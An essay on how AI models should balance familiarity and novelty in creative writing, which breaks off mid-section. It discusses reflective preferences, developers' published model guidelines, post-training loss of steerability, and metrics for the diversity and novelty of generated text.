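Aiming for differences between responses is more promising than rewarding one kind of oddness. Azad and Baten prompted three models to write as 32 personalities, and diversity rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The diversity of GPT-5.4's slogans rose from 18% to about 93% of the diversity of people's slogans. Nguyen and colleagues also found more diversity in most settings when they used five models and a range of personas. Neither study followed readers over time, though, and 32 personalities could eventually become as recognizable as Elias.

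## The case for serving what people want on reflection

Suppose a woman enters a short-story competition that allows AI help. She gives a model her notes about her grandmother's fish stall and asks for "something polished". The model writes four drafts. One keeps several of her odd phrases, but she submits the smoothest. A week later she rereads it and wishes it sounded like her own work.

A person's **stated preference** is what they say they want, and hers was for polish. A **revealed preference** is what a person's choices, clicks or ratings suggest they want, and hers was for the smoothest draft, even though it had lost her voice. A **reflective preference** is what a person would want after thinking it over with good information and the alternatives in view. Her regret suggests that hers was for a story that sounded like her, but this is only a clue, because she may have been reacting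 to the news that she lost.

If a model's job is to carry out the instruction, this one did its job. The rival view is that it should have aimed at what she would want on reflection. On that view, neither familiarity nor novelty matters in itself, and what the model should write depends on what the person would endorse.

### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt explains how people can want something and be unhappy about wanting it. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as send in the smooth draft. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt (2005) writes that people notice what they feel and then approve or disapprove of it, and that they may want to stay as they are or to be different.

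The entrant might enjoy smooth prose and wish she didn't, while another might enjoy it and be content with that because he only wants the prize money. Both would pick the same draft, so a model can't learn the difference between them from their choices.

The second-order desire may not be the real one, since the entrant may disapprove of smooth prose only because a tutor once sneered at it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt's emphasis shifted over twenty-five years, from whether people own their desires toward whether they identify with them wholeheartedly. For a creative request, then, a passing regret shouldn't count for much unless the person stands by it.

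Frankfurt also thinks that the ability to examine ourselves impairs "our capacity for untroubled spontaneity". A model that responded to every request for a limerick by asking whether the user wanted to be someone who likes limericks would harm users as well as annoy them.

### The idealized adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives a more exact account of what is good for a person. He imagines A+, a version of a person A who reasons flawlessly and has complete, vivid knowledge of A's psychology and circumstances. Something is good for A, roughly, if A+ would want A to want it in A's actual situation.

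Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill in a foreign country and has "a craving for the familiar: a tall glass of milk". He can't tell from how he feels that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, would want him to want clear liquids, although Lonnie now finds them distasteful.

Railton asks what A+ would want for A, not for itself. A version of the entrant who had read every story ever published would probably be tired of grandmothers in fiction, but her boredom is irrelevant because her advice is for a woman with ordinary reading habits and a deadline on Friday. So a better-informed adviser wouldn't necessarily recommend novelty. Railton also allows that the adviser might find several alternatives equally good, so there may be no single draft that the entrant would want on reflection.

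Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the account either lacks normative force or is circular. The entrant could reasonably ask why she should care what an imaginary woman would advise. If the answer is that this woman knows what is good for her, the account relies on the idea it was supposed to explain. This is a serious problem for a definition of the good, but it seems less serious for a rule of thumb about stories. Imagining the adviser is still a useful way to consider what the entrant didn't know when she chose, such as how the draft would sound to her a week later.

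### Chips and salad

Developers can't consult A+, but they have records of what users choose. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why such records can mislead even a company that only wants its users to be happy. It gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping the host will take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been fine.

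Their mathematical model divides a user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. The user consumes items one after another, and four numbers describe what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the thoughtful self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the thoughtful self still wants more.
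- *p* is the chance that an item pulls the impulsive self straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

If the user takes part at all, then on average

items consumed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the time the user is glad to spend, and the second covers the time after the thoughtful self would rather have stopped. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the results look like this:

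| Content | q | p | Items consumed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Both changes double the number of items consumed, so a company that sees only this number can't tell which one it has made. If *p* rose any further, the thoughtful self would expect a loss and the user would quit.

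Someone who asks a model for "one more version" twenty times could be in either situation. The entrant's case is a bit different, since she chose one draft and may have chosen it carefully. If she made a mistake, it was because she didn't know how she would feel later, so a pause that lets the thoughtful self take over might not help her. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the thoughtful self's preferences are the person's actual ones. That is a reasonable modeling choice, but a critic of this position would dispute it.

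Preference tuning has a related problem, because its standard formula treats a rater's mistakes as random noise. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that people depart from their best choices in systematic ways. If raters tend to choose the smoother story and regret it later, or favor text simply because it is familiar, collecting more quick ratings won't cancel the error, and the reward model will learn it as if it were a preference.

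### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as only a partial solution. Informed preferences work well when someone lacks a fact, as Lonnie does. But people's tastes also change without anyone correcting a mistake. Someone may practice an art form to appreciate it better. A reader who spends a year on experimental poetry may come to love poems she would hate today, and it isn't obvious that her later taste is the more informed one.

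They suggest that a general-purpose model should instead act like a good assistant, one that doesn't assume it knows a person's values for certain. It recognizes when options are hard to compare and helps the person choose without pretending to know which is best. It understands that the person's values can take priority over an immediate request, and it leaves room for those values to change without manipulating them. Some developers already ask their models to consider users' longer-term goals.

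For the entrant, the model might add a sentence or two to the drafts, noting that one is the smoothest and another keeps more of her phrasing, and leave the choice to her. If she had said she was trying to find her own style, it could reasonably put the draft with more of her phrasing first. Likewise, a reader who says he wishes he enjoyed unrhymed poems has given the model a reason to offer him one, even if he has always picked rhymed ones.

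### Satisfied, but not in their own voice

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested how people feel about writing that a model has largely done for them. They asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o-mini, to use however they liked.

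Participants used the model very differently. Twelve refused to have it generate any of their essay. Abdulhai and colleagues put 28 people in a light-use group. To qualify, participants had to report that the model had generated less than 40% of the text, and their transcripts had to confirm this. The other 27 were heavy users.

Heavy users reported being less creative than people who wrote unaided (p = 0.0385), and they were much less likely to feel the essay was in their own voice (p < 0.001). But they reported being about as satisfied with the essay and struggling about as much to write it. Light users answered all of these questions much like the unaided group.

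This is weaker evidence for reflective preferences than it first appears. People accepted the result while recognizing that something was missing, as someone who favors reflective preferences would predict. But the creativity question asked participants how creative *they* had been in writing the essay, and people who let a model write most of it would naturally give a low answer. The voice question has the same problem. Participants also chose how much to use the model, so heavy users may have been people who already cared less about the essay. And they answered right after finishing a paid task on a set topic, when "satisfied" may have meant little more than "done", and were not asked again a week later.

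The satisfaction result therefore has two readings. Perhaps voice matters little to people writing an essay for a few dollars, in which case they got what they wanted even on reflection. Or perhaps immediate satisfaction is a poor measure of what they would want on reflection. The study doesn't settle which is right, and the result could easily be different for people writing a story about their grandmother for a competition.

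Other research suggests that writers' satisfaction can fall as a model does more of the writing. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) describes a study by Dhillon and colleagues in which next-paragraph suggestions improved the quality of people's writing, but longer completions made the writers less satisfied by undermining their independence. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) looked at people who wrote letters and reflections about gratitude with AI support, a task much closer to a eulogy. About 8% of them raised concerns about authenticity or voice, including one who felt that the writing "needed to be genuine and sincerely written in my own words". Voice may therefore matter a great deal to some people and hardly at all to most.

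Abdulhai and colleagues think a model should aim to produce text like what the person would have written had they put in the time and effort. This is a kind of reflective standard, but stricter than Railton's. The entrant's adviser might want her to have a story better than any she could write alone, as long as it still sounded like her.

### Who decides

A model that acted on its guesses about what people would want on reflection could be insufferable. If the entrant asks for polish, the model might give her rough sentences because it predicts she will be grateful next week. She can't check that prediction, and "you would want this if you knew more" could excuse nearly anything, including whatever suits the developer.

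The best reply to this charge of paternalism separates what is good for someone from who gets to decide. Railton's account is about what is good for someone, and it doesn't justify imposing the adviser's advice. A waiter who notices that Lonnie is dehydrated can say so and bring water along with the milk, but he shouldn't refuse to serve the milk. Similarly, the model should write the polished draft the entrant asked for. It can add an alternative that keeps her voice and briefly say how the two differ.

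This answers most of the objection, though offering alternatives also influences people. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, every extra option is another chance to appeal to the user's impulsive self. They found that the number of options that keeps people engaged longest therefore tends to be higher than the number that serves them best, with some exceptions. Offering a dozen drafts might only make it easier to pick the flashiest. Two or three that differ in a way the user can understand seem safer, and one participant in the gratitude study asked for "three to choose between".

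The model could also make its own predictions come true. If it keeps telling people that a distinctive voice matters most, they may start to regret their smooth drafts because it told them to. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly constructs people's preferences. A developer who measures only whether a system satisfies users' expressed preferences can't tell whether it respects their agency or has changed what they want. An assistant should therefore describe how the drafts differ, and be more reluctant to say which one the user ought to prefer.

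### Finding out what people would want

Developers can't directly observe what people would want on reflection, or train a model on it directly, but several methods approximate it better than asking people to choose quickly between two drafts.

Asking takes the least effort. The entrant can answer "Should this sound like you, or like a professional?" in a few seconds, and the question raises an issue she would otherwise notice a week too late. The model could also ask for a page of her earlier writing. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) investigates this kind of personalization as a way to anchor a writer's voice, so that text adopted from a model feels more like the writer's own. Showing alternatives also helps, because many people can't say what they want from a story until they see two versions of it.

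Developers could also ask for ratings later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects one evaluation around the time of a conversation and asks for another after it detects a later event that may be related. For the entrant, that event might be reading the story aloud to her family. Gebreegziabher and colleagues note that detecting such an event doesn't show that the conversation caused it.

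Delayed ratings would be much scarcer than clicks, and many people wouldn't bother to reply. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using scarce survey answers to learn where behavior can be trusted. If nearly everyone who picked a birthday verse still likes it a month later, a developer can keep learning from quick choices about birthday verses. If a third of competition entrants regret their drafts, the developer should give less weight to quick choices about competition stories. But the model shouldn't be trained simply to minimize regret, because it could do that by refusing to write anything.

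Even good surveys will leave some of the difficulty unresolved. Railton concedes that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to change them, so asking about them disturbs what the developer is trying to measure. It's also unclear when to ask. The entrant may dislike the story after a week, be proud of it when it wins a prize, and find it embarrassing ten years later. A later judgment has the benefit of experience, but it can also reflect a bad mood or what her friends said. Delayed ratings are better treated as additional evidence than as the final answer.

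### When reflection favors the familiar

Reflection may not lead users away from familiar stories, though people who favor this position often seem to expect it to. Parents, for example, may be even happier with an ordinary bedtime story after trying an unusual one on a tired child.

Railton's theory allows for this. He accepts that some people's good may include things that others find "philistine", and he would rather call such things aesthetically poor than deny that they could be good for anyone. Lonnie's case also doesn't show that cravings for the familiar are mistaken. The milk was bad for him because he was dehydrated, and a thirsty traveler who craved a familiar glass of water would have been right to want it.

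A defender should accept this point. If people have seen good alternatives and still choose Elias and his lighthouse, the model should write about Elias, because serving reflective preferences isn't a disguised way of favoring novelty. But on this view, we can't infer that people would choose Elias from their accepting him when he was the only character on offer.

This reply means that serving what people want on reflection may not protect the wider culture. Complete information wouldn't resolve the dilemma of the 100 writers in the earlier example. An adviser who knew everything about one writer's situation, and cared only about her, would still tell her to take the model's draft. She would have a reason to refuse only if, on reflection, she also cared about how taking it harmed the other 99.

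## The case for letting the task and the user decide

Each of the three positions so far works better for some requests than for others. Meeting expectations suits a eulogy, novelty is more useful to a copywriter, and the woman with the fish-stall story needed help that took account of how she would feel a week later. On the fourth view, no single default fits all creative work, so the model should judge how much surprise the task allows, and the user should control how surprising the work is within that limit.

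### Which differences matter

In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) sort requests into eight categories. For each category, they specify what makes two responses meaningfully different to a user, which they call functional diversity.

| Kind of task | Example | What counts as a meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing, since the answers should agree |
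| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die | Another random result |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Another method that reaches the same answer |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a room for comfort and low energy use | Another way of solving the problem |
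| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Other creative elements, such as plot, genre, setting or tone |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Another view |

When a user asks how many divisors 196 has, the correct answer is always nine, so only the method can vary. A story can vary in almost everything, but new wording alone doesn't make it a different story. If the lighthouse keeper is called Mara instead of Elias, and the sea is as still as pewter instead of slate, the user has still received the same story. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that models asked to "Write a metaphor involving time" tended to compare time to a river. Rewording that comparison wouldn't help a user who wanted a choice of metaphors.

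The taxonomy also shows why a blanket push for variety is a mistake. Jain and colleagues sampled five responses to each question with one correct answer. Higher temperatures and general instructions to be diverse produced about two different answers on average, at least one of which had to be wrong. With instructions tailored to the category, the three commercial models they tested consistently gave one answer.

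To check the categories against ordinary judgment, 22 people labeled 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as "same" or "different". Half saw the taxonomy's criterion for the task and half did not. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90. But individual judges agreed with one another 99% of the time on questions with one correct answer and only 74% of the time on creative writing, the lowest figure for any category in the study. Only five of the prompts were creative, so the 74% is rough. Still, if people disagree about whether two stories are really different, that is a reason to let the person asking decide.

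The taxonomy alone is too coarse for choosing between expectation and novelty. Its "creative writing" category covers a limerick, a condolence card and an experimental poem. A model can use the category to identify what could vary between responses, but not to decide how far a response should depart from what its audience knows. To decide that, the model also has to consider who will read the work, what it is for, and whether the user gets a second try. Even to use the taxonomy, a model must recognize the category, which commercial models did correctly about 85% of the time and smaller open-weight models only about half the time.

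### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes a guideline called "Be creative". In suitable contexts, such as brainstorming and entertainment, a model should aim for "delightful surprise" and shouldn't always choose the safest or most predictable option. It also shouldn't sacrifice truthfulness, clarity or usefulness to be creative.

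In one example, a user types "what to call my podcast about real estate in vegas? something witty". The approved response suggests *Leaving Las Vegas?*, *The House Always Wins* and *From the Suburbs to the Strip*. The rejected one offers "vegas living" and "homes in vegas", which OpenAI labels common or cliché. The user asked for wit, so the rejected response doesn't follow the instruction. The approved names are hardly daring, since many people in Las Vegas real estate have probably made the pun *The House Always Wins*. OpenAI has only mild surprise in mind here, and most audiences would readily accept it.

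The other example is a bakery's tweet about 40% off for Mother's Day. The rejected response only repeats the offer. The approved one contains three labeled tweets: one highlights particular pastries, one presents them as a sweet gift, and one is "a little cheeky" ("You're probably already Mom's favorite"). The model then asks whether the baker wants to add anything about the brand. The request didn't mention wit, so this example goes further than the podcast one in treating a plain request as a chance to write something livelier.

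OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, and "Be creative" is a guideline, the lowest rank. The user's instructions outrank it, instructions from developers who build products on the model outrank the user's, and neither users nor developers can override the highest-ranking rules. Context alone can override a guideline. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly sets aside the guideline against swearing. Someone who asks for a condolence card probably sets aside "Be creative" in the same way, at least where it would lead to jokes. OpenAI prefers to make as many instructions as possible guidelines, so that users have more control and the model is less paternalistic.

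That text dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2025) left the wording of "Be creative" unchanged in the October edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list further updates in December 2025 and August 2026. They mention no change to the guideline, though both updates included small edits.

The October edition also covers users' longer-term goals. If a conversation seems to be moving away from those goals, the model should note this "briefly and respectfully" and respect the user's decision. OpenAI's example is a user who wants a resignation letter for tomorrow but has previously told the model about saving for a house. In the approved response, the model raises the conflict and suggests alternatives before drafting the letter. That might be reasonable when someone's income is at risk, but it would irritate someone who asked for a poem. If a user who is learning to write verse asks for a finished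 birthday poem, the model can write it and offer in one line to help with the next one.

In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues generally prefer cultivating judgment to setting specific rules. They accept that rules make a model more predictable, but argue that rules often fail to anticipate a situation. They also think that training a narrow behavior can have broad effects. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping. By the same reasoning, a rule that every story must surprise could teach a model to care about looking clever, though this is speculation.

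The two companies take fairly similar positions on users' deeper goals. Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest", and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If Claude disagrees with a user's approach, it can voice its concern but should then do what the user asked. For a creative request, that might mean warning a user that a joke about his brother's divorce could hurt, and then writing the joke.

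These documents are evidence of what the companies intend, which may differ from what their models do. OpenAI describes its document as partly a target and doesn't claim that its models already meet it perfectly.

### Handing over the choice

When a task leaves the balance between expectation and novelty open, a model can show the user several contrasting options. The contrast matters more than the number. A baker who asks for a tweet gets more of a choice from three that differ in tone than from three versions of the same pun. Labeling each tweet by tone, such as "cheeky", also helps her choose without reading them all in full. But if a thousand bakeries get the same three tweets, shoppers will still see the same lines from many of them.

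A model can also ask one clarifying question. OpenAI advises models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of being asked, and usually to make an attempt first. Its example of an exception is a request for a Valentine's card to a husband, where the approved response asks about the tone and any special memories because a completely generic card wouldn't help much. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean Rochester, New York, and mention the assumption.

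The earlier comparison between the costs of unwanted surprise (*S*) and unwanted dullness (*D*) also gives a rough test for when to ask. If a share *p* of people want the ordinary version, always writing it costs (1 − p) × D on average, and always writing the unusual one costs p × S. If a question costs the user *Q* and its answer settles the matter, then asking is worthwhile when

Q < the smaller of p × S and (1 − p) × D

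Suppose that 60% of people want an ordinary birthday verse and that either mistake carries a loss of 1. The best guess has an expected loss of 0.4, so asking which kind the user wants is worthwhile if the question bothers them less than that. For a eulogy, *p* might be 0.98 and *S* might be 10. The ordinary version has an expected loss of only 0.02, so asking "conventional or experimental?" would waste a grieving daughter's time, though asking what her father was like would still be well worth it.

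When the model has good reason to try an unusual version, it can **state the creative risk** in a sentence, such as "I wrote this as a weather forecast, and can do a plain version if you prefer." As with the assumption about Rochester, the user learns that the model made a choice and can reverse it in a few words.

**Editing requests** call for a strict reading. For tasks such as translating or reformatting a text, OpenAI tells models to change only what the user asked them to change, though in a conversation they may point out other problems. Askell and colleagues similarly think that a user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want radical changes. Oddities in the text may be deliberate, and a model that removes them substitutes its own taste for the writer's.

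A critique allows more comment than an edit. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku. The approved response points out that the poem doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables, says this is fine in a modern haiku, and suggests trying the pattern. The rejected response praises the poem without mentioning the pattern. The user needs to know about the pattern to decide whether to follow it.

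### A poem for a retirement party

Suppose a man types "poem for my dad's retirement party, he fixed elevators for 35 years". Relatives and colleagues will hear the poem once, so the task calls for something short, warm and easy to follow by ear. It leaves the form, the exact tone and the jokes open.

The model has almost no information about the father, and a poem that would suit any elevator mechanic would be a poor present. So it responds with a single question about whether there is a job he still talks about. The son replies that his father, Frank, once talked to a frightened woman through a jammed door for an hour, mostly about roses.

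The model then writes two poems. One opens "For thirty-five years, if you pressed and it rose, / it was Frank you should thank, with the grease on his nose." The other is written as a maintenance log, with entries such as "Floor 9. Doors jammed. One passenger, frightened. Discussed roses until the motor caught." The model adds a note that the log may be more moving but is riskier, because the guests will need a few lines to realize it's a poem.

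The son picks the log, changes some entries himself, and asks the model to fix his typos. The model corrects "recieved" and leaves the clipped sentences alone, since they suit a log. It also mentions that Floor 7 appears twice but doesn't renumber it, because Frank may have gone back there.

If the request had come through a program with nobody to answer, the model couldn't have asked its question or offered a choice. OpenAI recommends clarifying questions only when a person is present. The rhymed poem would then be safer to send.

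### Users who don't steer, and models that can't

Many users won't do as much work as the son did. They will type a few words and take the first poem. In OpenAI's bakery example, the baker asks only for a line about free shipping, and the model chooses one of the three tweets for her. If most people behave like this, a policy of letting the user decide will mostly give them the model's default.

The control might also stop working. Steerability is how reliably a model departs from its default when told to. A model can have a narrow default and still be fully steerable. For example, it might suggest recipes with meat until it learns that the user is vegan, and then stop. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) examined whether training that narrows the default also weakens the ability to switch, and found that post-training can damage steerability.

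The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism and collectivism. They trained a separate copy of each model toward each end of six dimensions, which makes 12 training runs per model. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tested direct preference optimization on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning from human feedback on Llama 3.1. For testing, they set aside a third of the questions on most topics and every question about work and family.

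At points throughout training, they measured three things on the questions they had kept back:

- The default, which is what the model chooses when the prompt favors neither side.
- Steerability, which is whether it follows an instruction to answer from a given side. A question counts only if the model can follow the instruction for both sides.
- Recognition, which is whether it can tell which answer belongs to which side.

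With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all of these questions early in the first pass through the training data. They were highly steerable at first, but with more training they increasingly gave the trained answer regardless of the instruction. By the end, Llama 3.1's steerability was close to zero. Steerability also declined with the other training methods, and it declined more when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weaker. When the models answered in their own words, steerability lasted longer but eventually fell too.

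A model might fail to follow an instruction because it refuses or because it can't identify which answer the instruction calls for. Most of the failures had the second cause, since recognition fell at about the same rate as steerability. In creative work, the equivalent would be a model that is told to make a lighthouse story stranger and only changes the lamp, because it can no longer distinguish a strange story from an ordinary one with added decoration.

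This experiment differs from a commercial assistant that writes stories, because its questions concerned cultural values and its training pushed in only one direction. Dierking and colleagues don't intend the setup to describe deployed models, whose training combines many objectives. But the experiment does show that a developer can't assume a narrow default is harmless just because users can ask for something else. If raters consistently favor polished, lyrical stories, a model could plausibly become worse at writing blunt ones on request, but that would need a direct test.

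### Repairing the control

Dierking and colleagues restored lost steerability by briefly training the final versions of Llama 3.1 on recognition questions. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their trained default. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the improvement may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks. Even so, a developer apparently doesn't have to give up a sensible default to keep a model steerable.

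A developer could also make the default itself a mixture. Dierking and colleagues propose setting a target for how often each perspective should appear, and penalizing the model for straying from it. In their mathematical analysis, the best policy under such a target gives each perspective a share proportional to

(share under ordinary training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

where α runs from 0, which ignores the target, to 1, which matches it exactly. Applied to stories, suppose ordinary training would produce 95% conventional plots and 5% unusual ones, and the target is an even split. With α at 0.5, the result is about 81% and 19%. In preliminary tests on cultural values, a practical version of the method moved a model's answers closer to the target.

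In this analysis, the target changes only how often each perspective appears, not the mix of responses within each one. If nearly all of a model's unusual stories involve a shared washing machine, the method will produce more stories about shared washing machines. It would need to be combined with prompting or training methods that vary the stories.

None of this helps users who never say what they want. Dierking and colleagues consider steerability necessary but not sufficient, because in most conversations the model still has to work out what the person wants. For these users, the model has to rely mostly on the task. Offering contrasting options helps somewhat, but the first one is still the default for users who read no further. For a eulogy, the conventional version should come first. For slogans, a developer could vary which kind comes first from user to user, so that people who always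 take the first option don't all get the same kind of slogan.

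## How novelty and diversity are measured

Developers who want a model to write more surprising stories, or more varied ones by default, need a way to tell whether a change has worked. Reading thousands of stories after every training run is impractical, so researchers rely mostly on automatic measures. Most of the popular ones compare the texts in a set with one another, so they measure diversity, even though some have "novelty" in their names.

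### Counting word sequences

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. The simplest diversity measure, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-grams in a set of texts by the total number. Suppose three stories open like this:

- The keeper lit the lamp.
- The keeper lit the lamp.
- Someone moved my wet towels.

Each line has four two-word sequences, which makes 12 in all. Of these, 8 are different, so the score is 0.67. If the second line becomes "A guardian kindled his lantern", all 12 are different and the score rises to 1, although the first two stories still open with the same event.

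Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, report how badly this can mislead, using two collections of chat replies that Tevet and Berant had released. In one, a model wrote the replies at various temperatures. In the other, people wrote sets of replies that either made different points or made the same point in different words. Distinct-n had a rank correlation of 0.89 with temperature but only 0.34 with variety of content. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated.)

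Researchers can also measure novelty by comparing a text's word sequences with a huge body of earlier text. *Death of the Novel(ty)* used the training text of two open models to estimate how probable each word was, given the longest run of preceding words that appeared in that training text. Twenty-six professional writers then read passages from *New Yorker* stories and from AI models, and judged whether each marked expression made sense on its own, fit its context and was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria.

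The writers made 7,542 annotations and judged that about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for word-sequence novelty were not creative. For instance, GPT-5 described someone praying "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is rare wording but didn't fit the passage. The measure also undervalued plain wording. "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" scored very low, but a writer admired its foreshadowing.

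The 91% is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems, because the writers marked something as novel in only about 7% of their annotations. An increase of one standard deviation in the rarity of the wording nearly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. The measure is therefore somewhat informative, but a model trained to maximize it would probably produce many phrases that are unusual without being creative, such as "embarrassed chairs".

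### Distances between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a separate model assigns to a text. Training arranges these lists so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If we picture each list as an arrow, the usual measure of similarity, the cosine, is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The most common diversity score is the average distance over all pairs of texts, where

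distance between two texts = 1 − cosine similarity

This should handle the guardian and his lantern better than word counts do. But the average distance becomes less sensitive as a collection grows more diverse. If a large collection is split evenly among *m* completely different plots, the average distance is about 1 − 1/*m*. Going from two plots to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, while going from 100 to 200 raises it only from 0.99 to 0.995.

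*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 embedding-based measures of diversity. Su and colleagues tested them on collections that differed in one respect at a time. For stories, these would be the number of different plots (variety), how evenly the stories are spread over the plots (balance), and how different the plots are (disparity). They advise against using the average distance between embeddings, because several alternatives beat it on all three. They rank Graph Entropy, which summarizes a network built from the embeddings, first overall and the Vendi Score second. Their real-text test used single sentences from Wikipedia, so the ranking could change for whole stories.

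### Contradictions

Another approach uses an inference classifier, a model trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst run the classifier on every pair of responses in both directions, then add 1 for each contradiction, subtract 1 for each implication, and ignore neutral results. Three responses produce six results. If two are contradictions, three are neutral and one is an implication, the score is 2 − 1 = 1.

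A version that weights each prediction by the classifier's confidence had a correlation of 0.62 with variety of content in the replies people wrote, about the same as human raters' 0.63. That is impressive for chat, where "You're right" and "I think you're wrong" are the main alternatives. The metric seems a poor fit for fiction, because a story about a lighthouse doesn't contradict a story about a washing machine. The classifier would label most such pairs neutral, so a set of such stories would score close to zero. A version that counts neutral pairs as diverse doesn't fix this, since its correlation with variety of content was only 0.24.

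### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrow an idea from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat by its effective number of species. A forest with 99 oaks and one birch has two species but is hardly more diverse than a forest of oaks. For a set of *n* texts, one first fills in a table *K* with the similarity of every pair, from 0 to 1, and then divides every entry by *n*. The score is

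Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*. Eigenvalues are numbers that summarize the structure of a table like this. When texts are either identical or completely different, the eigenvalues that aren't zero are simply the share of the set that each group of identical texts takes up.

Take two identical lighthouse stories and one wholly different story about a washing machine:

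| | Lighthouse 1 | Lighthouse 2 | Washing machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lighthouse 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Washing machine | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After dividing by 3, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0 (the zero contributes nothing). The sum is therefore

−(2/3 × log 2/3 + 1/3 × log 1/3) ≈ 0.637

and exp(0.637) ≈ 1.89. The set contains about 1.89 effective stories. The answer is a little below 2 because the two plots aren't equally common. Three identical stories would score 1, and three wholly different ones would score 3.

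The score is only as accurate as the similarities used to compute it. If someone renames Elias and rewrites a few sentences, so that the similarity of the lighthouse stories falls from 1 to 0.9, the score rises to about 2.16, which overstates the variety the user has gained. Friedman and Dieng let users choose the similarity measure, and they say the score should be used alongside a measure of quality, because three different pages of gibberish would also score 3.

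### Counting responses a user would find different

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two responses as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. This definition is close to Jain and colleagues' functional diversity. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, 1,000 of them from real conversations with ChatGPT.

To apply the definition automatically, the researchers labeled 1,100 pairs of responses and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text, but 71% according to an appendix. The classifier is then used to sort a model's responses into groups. Each new response is compared with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. The number of groups among *k* responses is called distinct_k.

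A second score adds quality. It assumes that after each response the user asks for another with probability *p*, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8:

utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × uᵢ × newᵢ

Here *uᵢ* is a reward model's rating of response *i* from 1 to 10, and *newᵢ* is 1 if the response differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. Suppose the user gets two lighthouse stories and then the washing-machine story, each rated 8. The second lighthouse story adds nothing to the utility, which is about 5.4. If the washing-machine story had come second, the utility would have been 5.9, since more users would have stayed to read that story.

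Utility is a sensible summary for someone who browses several drafts, but it doesn't show whether a low score comes from weak writing or from repetition. Three different stories, each rated 5.4, would get the same score as the two lighthouse stories and the washing machine story, where the problem is repetition.

### Plots that come back

None of these scores measures in detail what happens within a story. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) illustrate this gap by having GPT-4 continue Kafka's "Give It Up" 100 times. In Kafka's story, a man asks a policeman the way to the station, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In GPT-4's continuations, the policeman told the man to take the second left 50 times and the second right 18 times, and 16 continuations mentioned a bakery.

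Their Sui Generis score (Latin for "of its own kind") measures how often a model comes up with the same plot element again:

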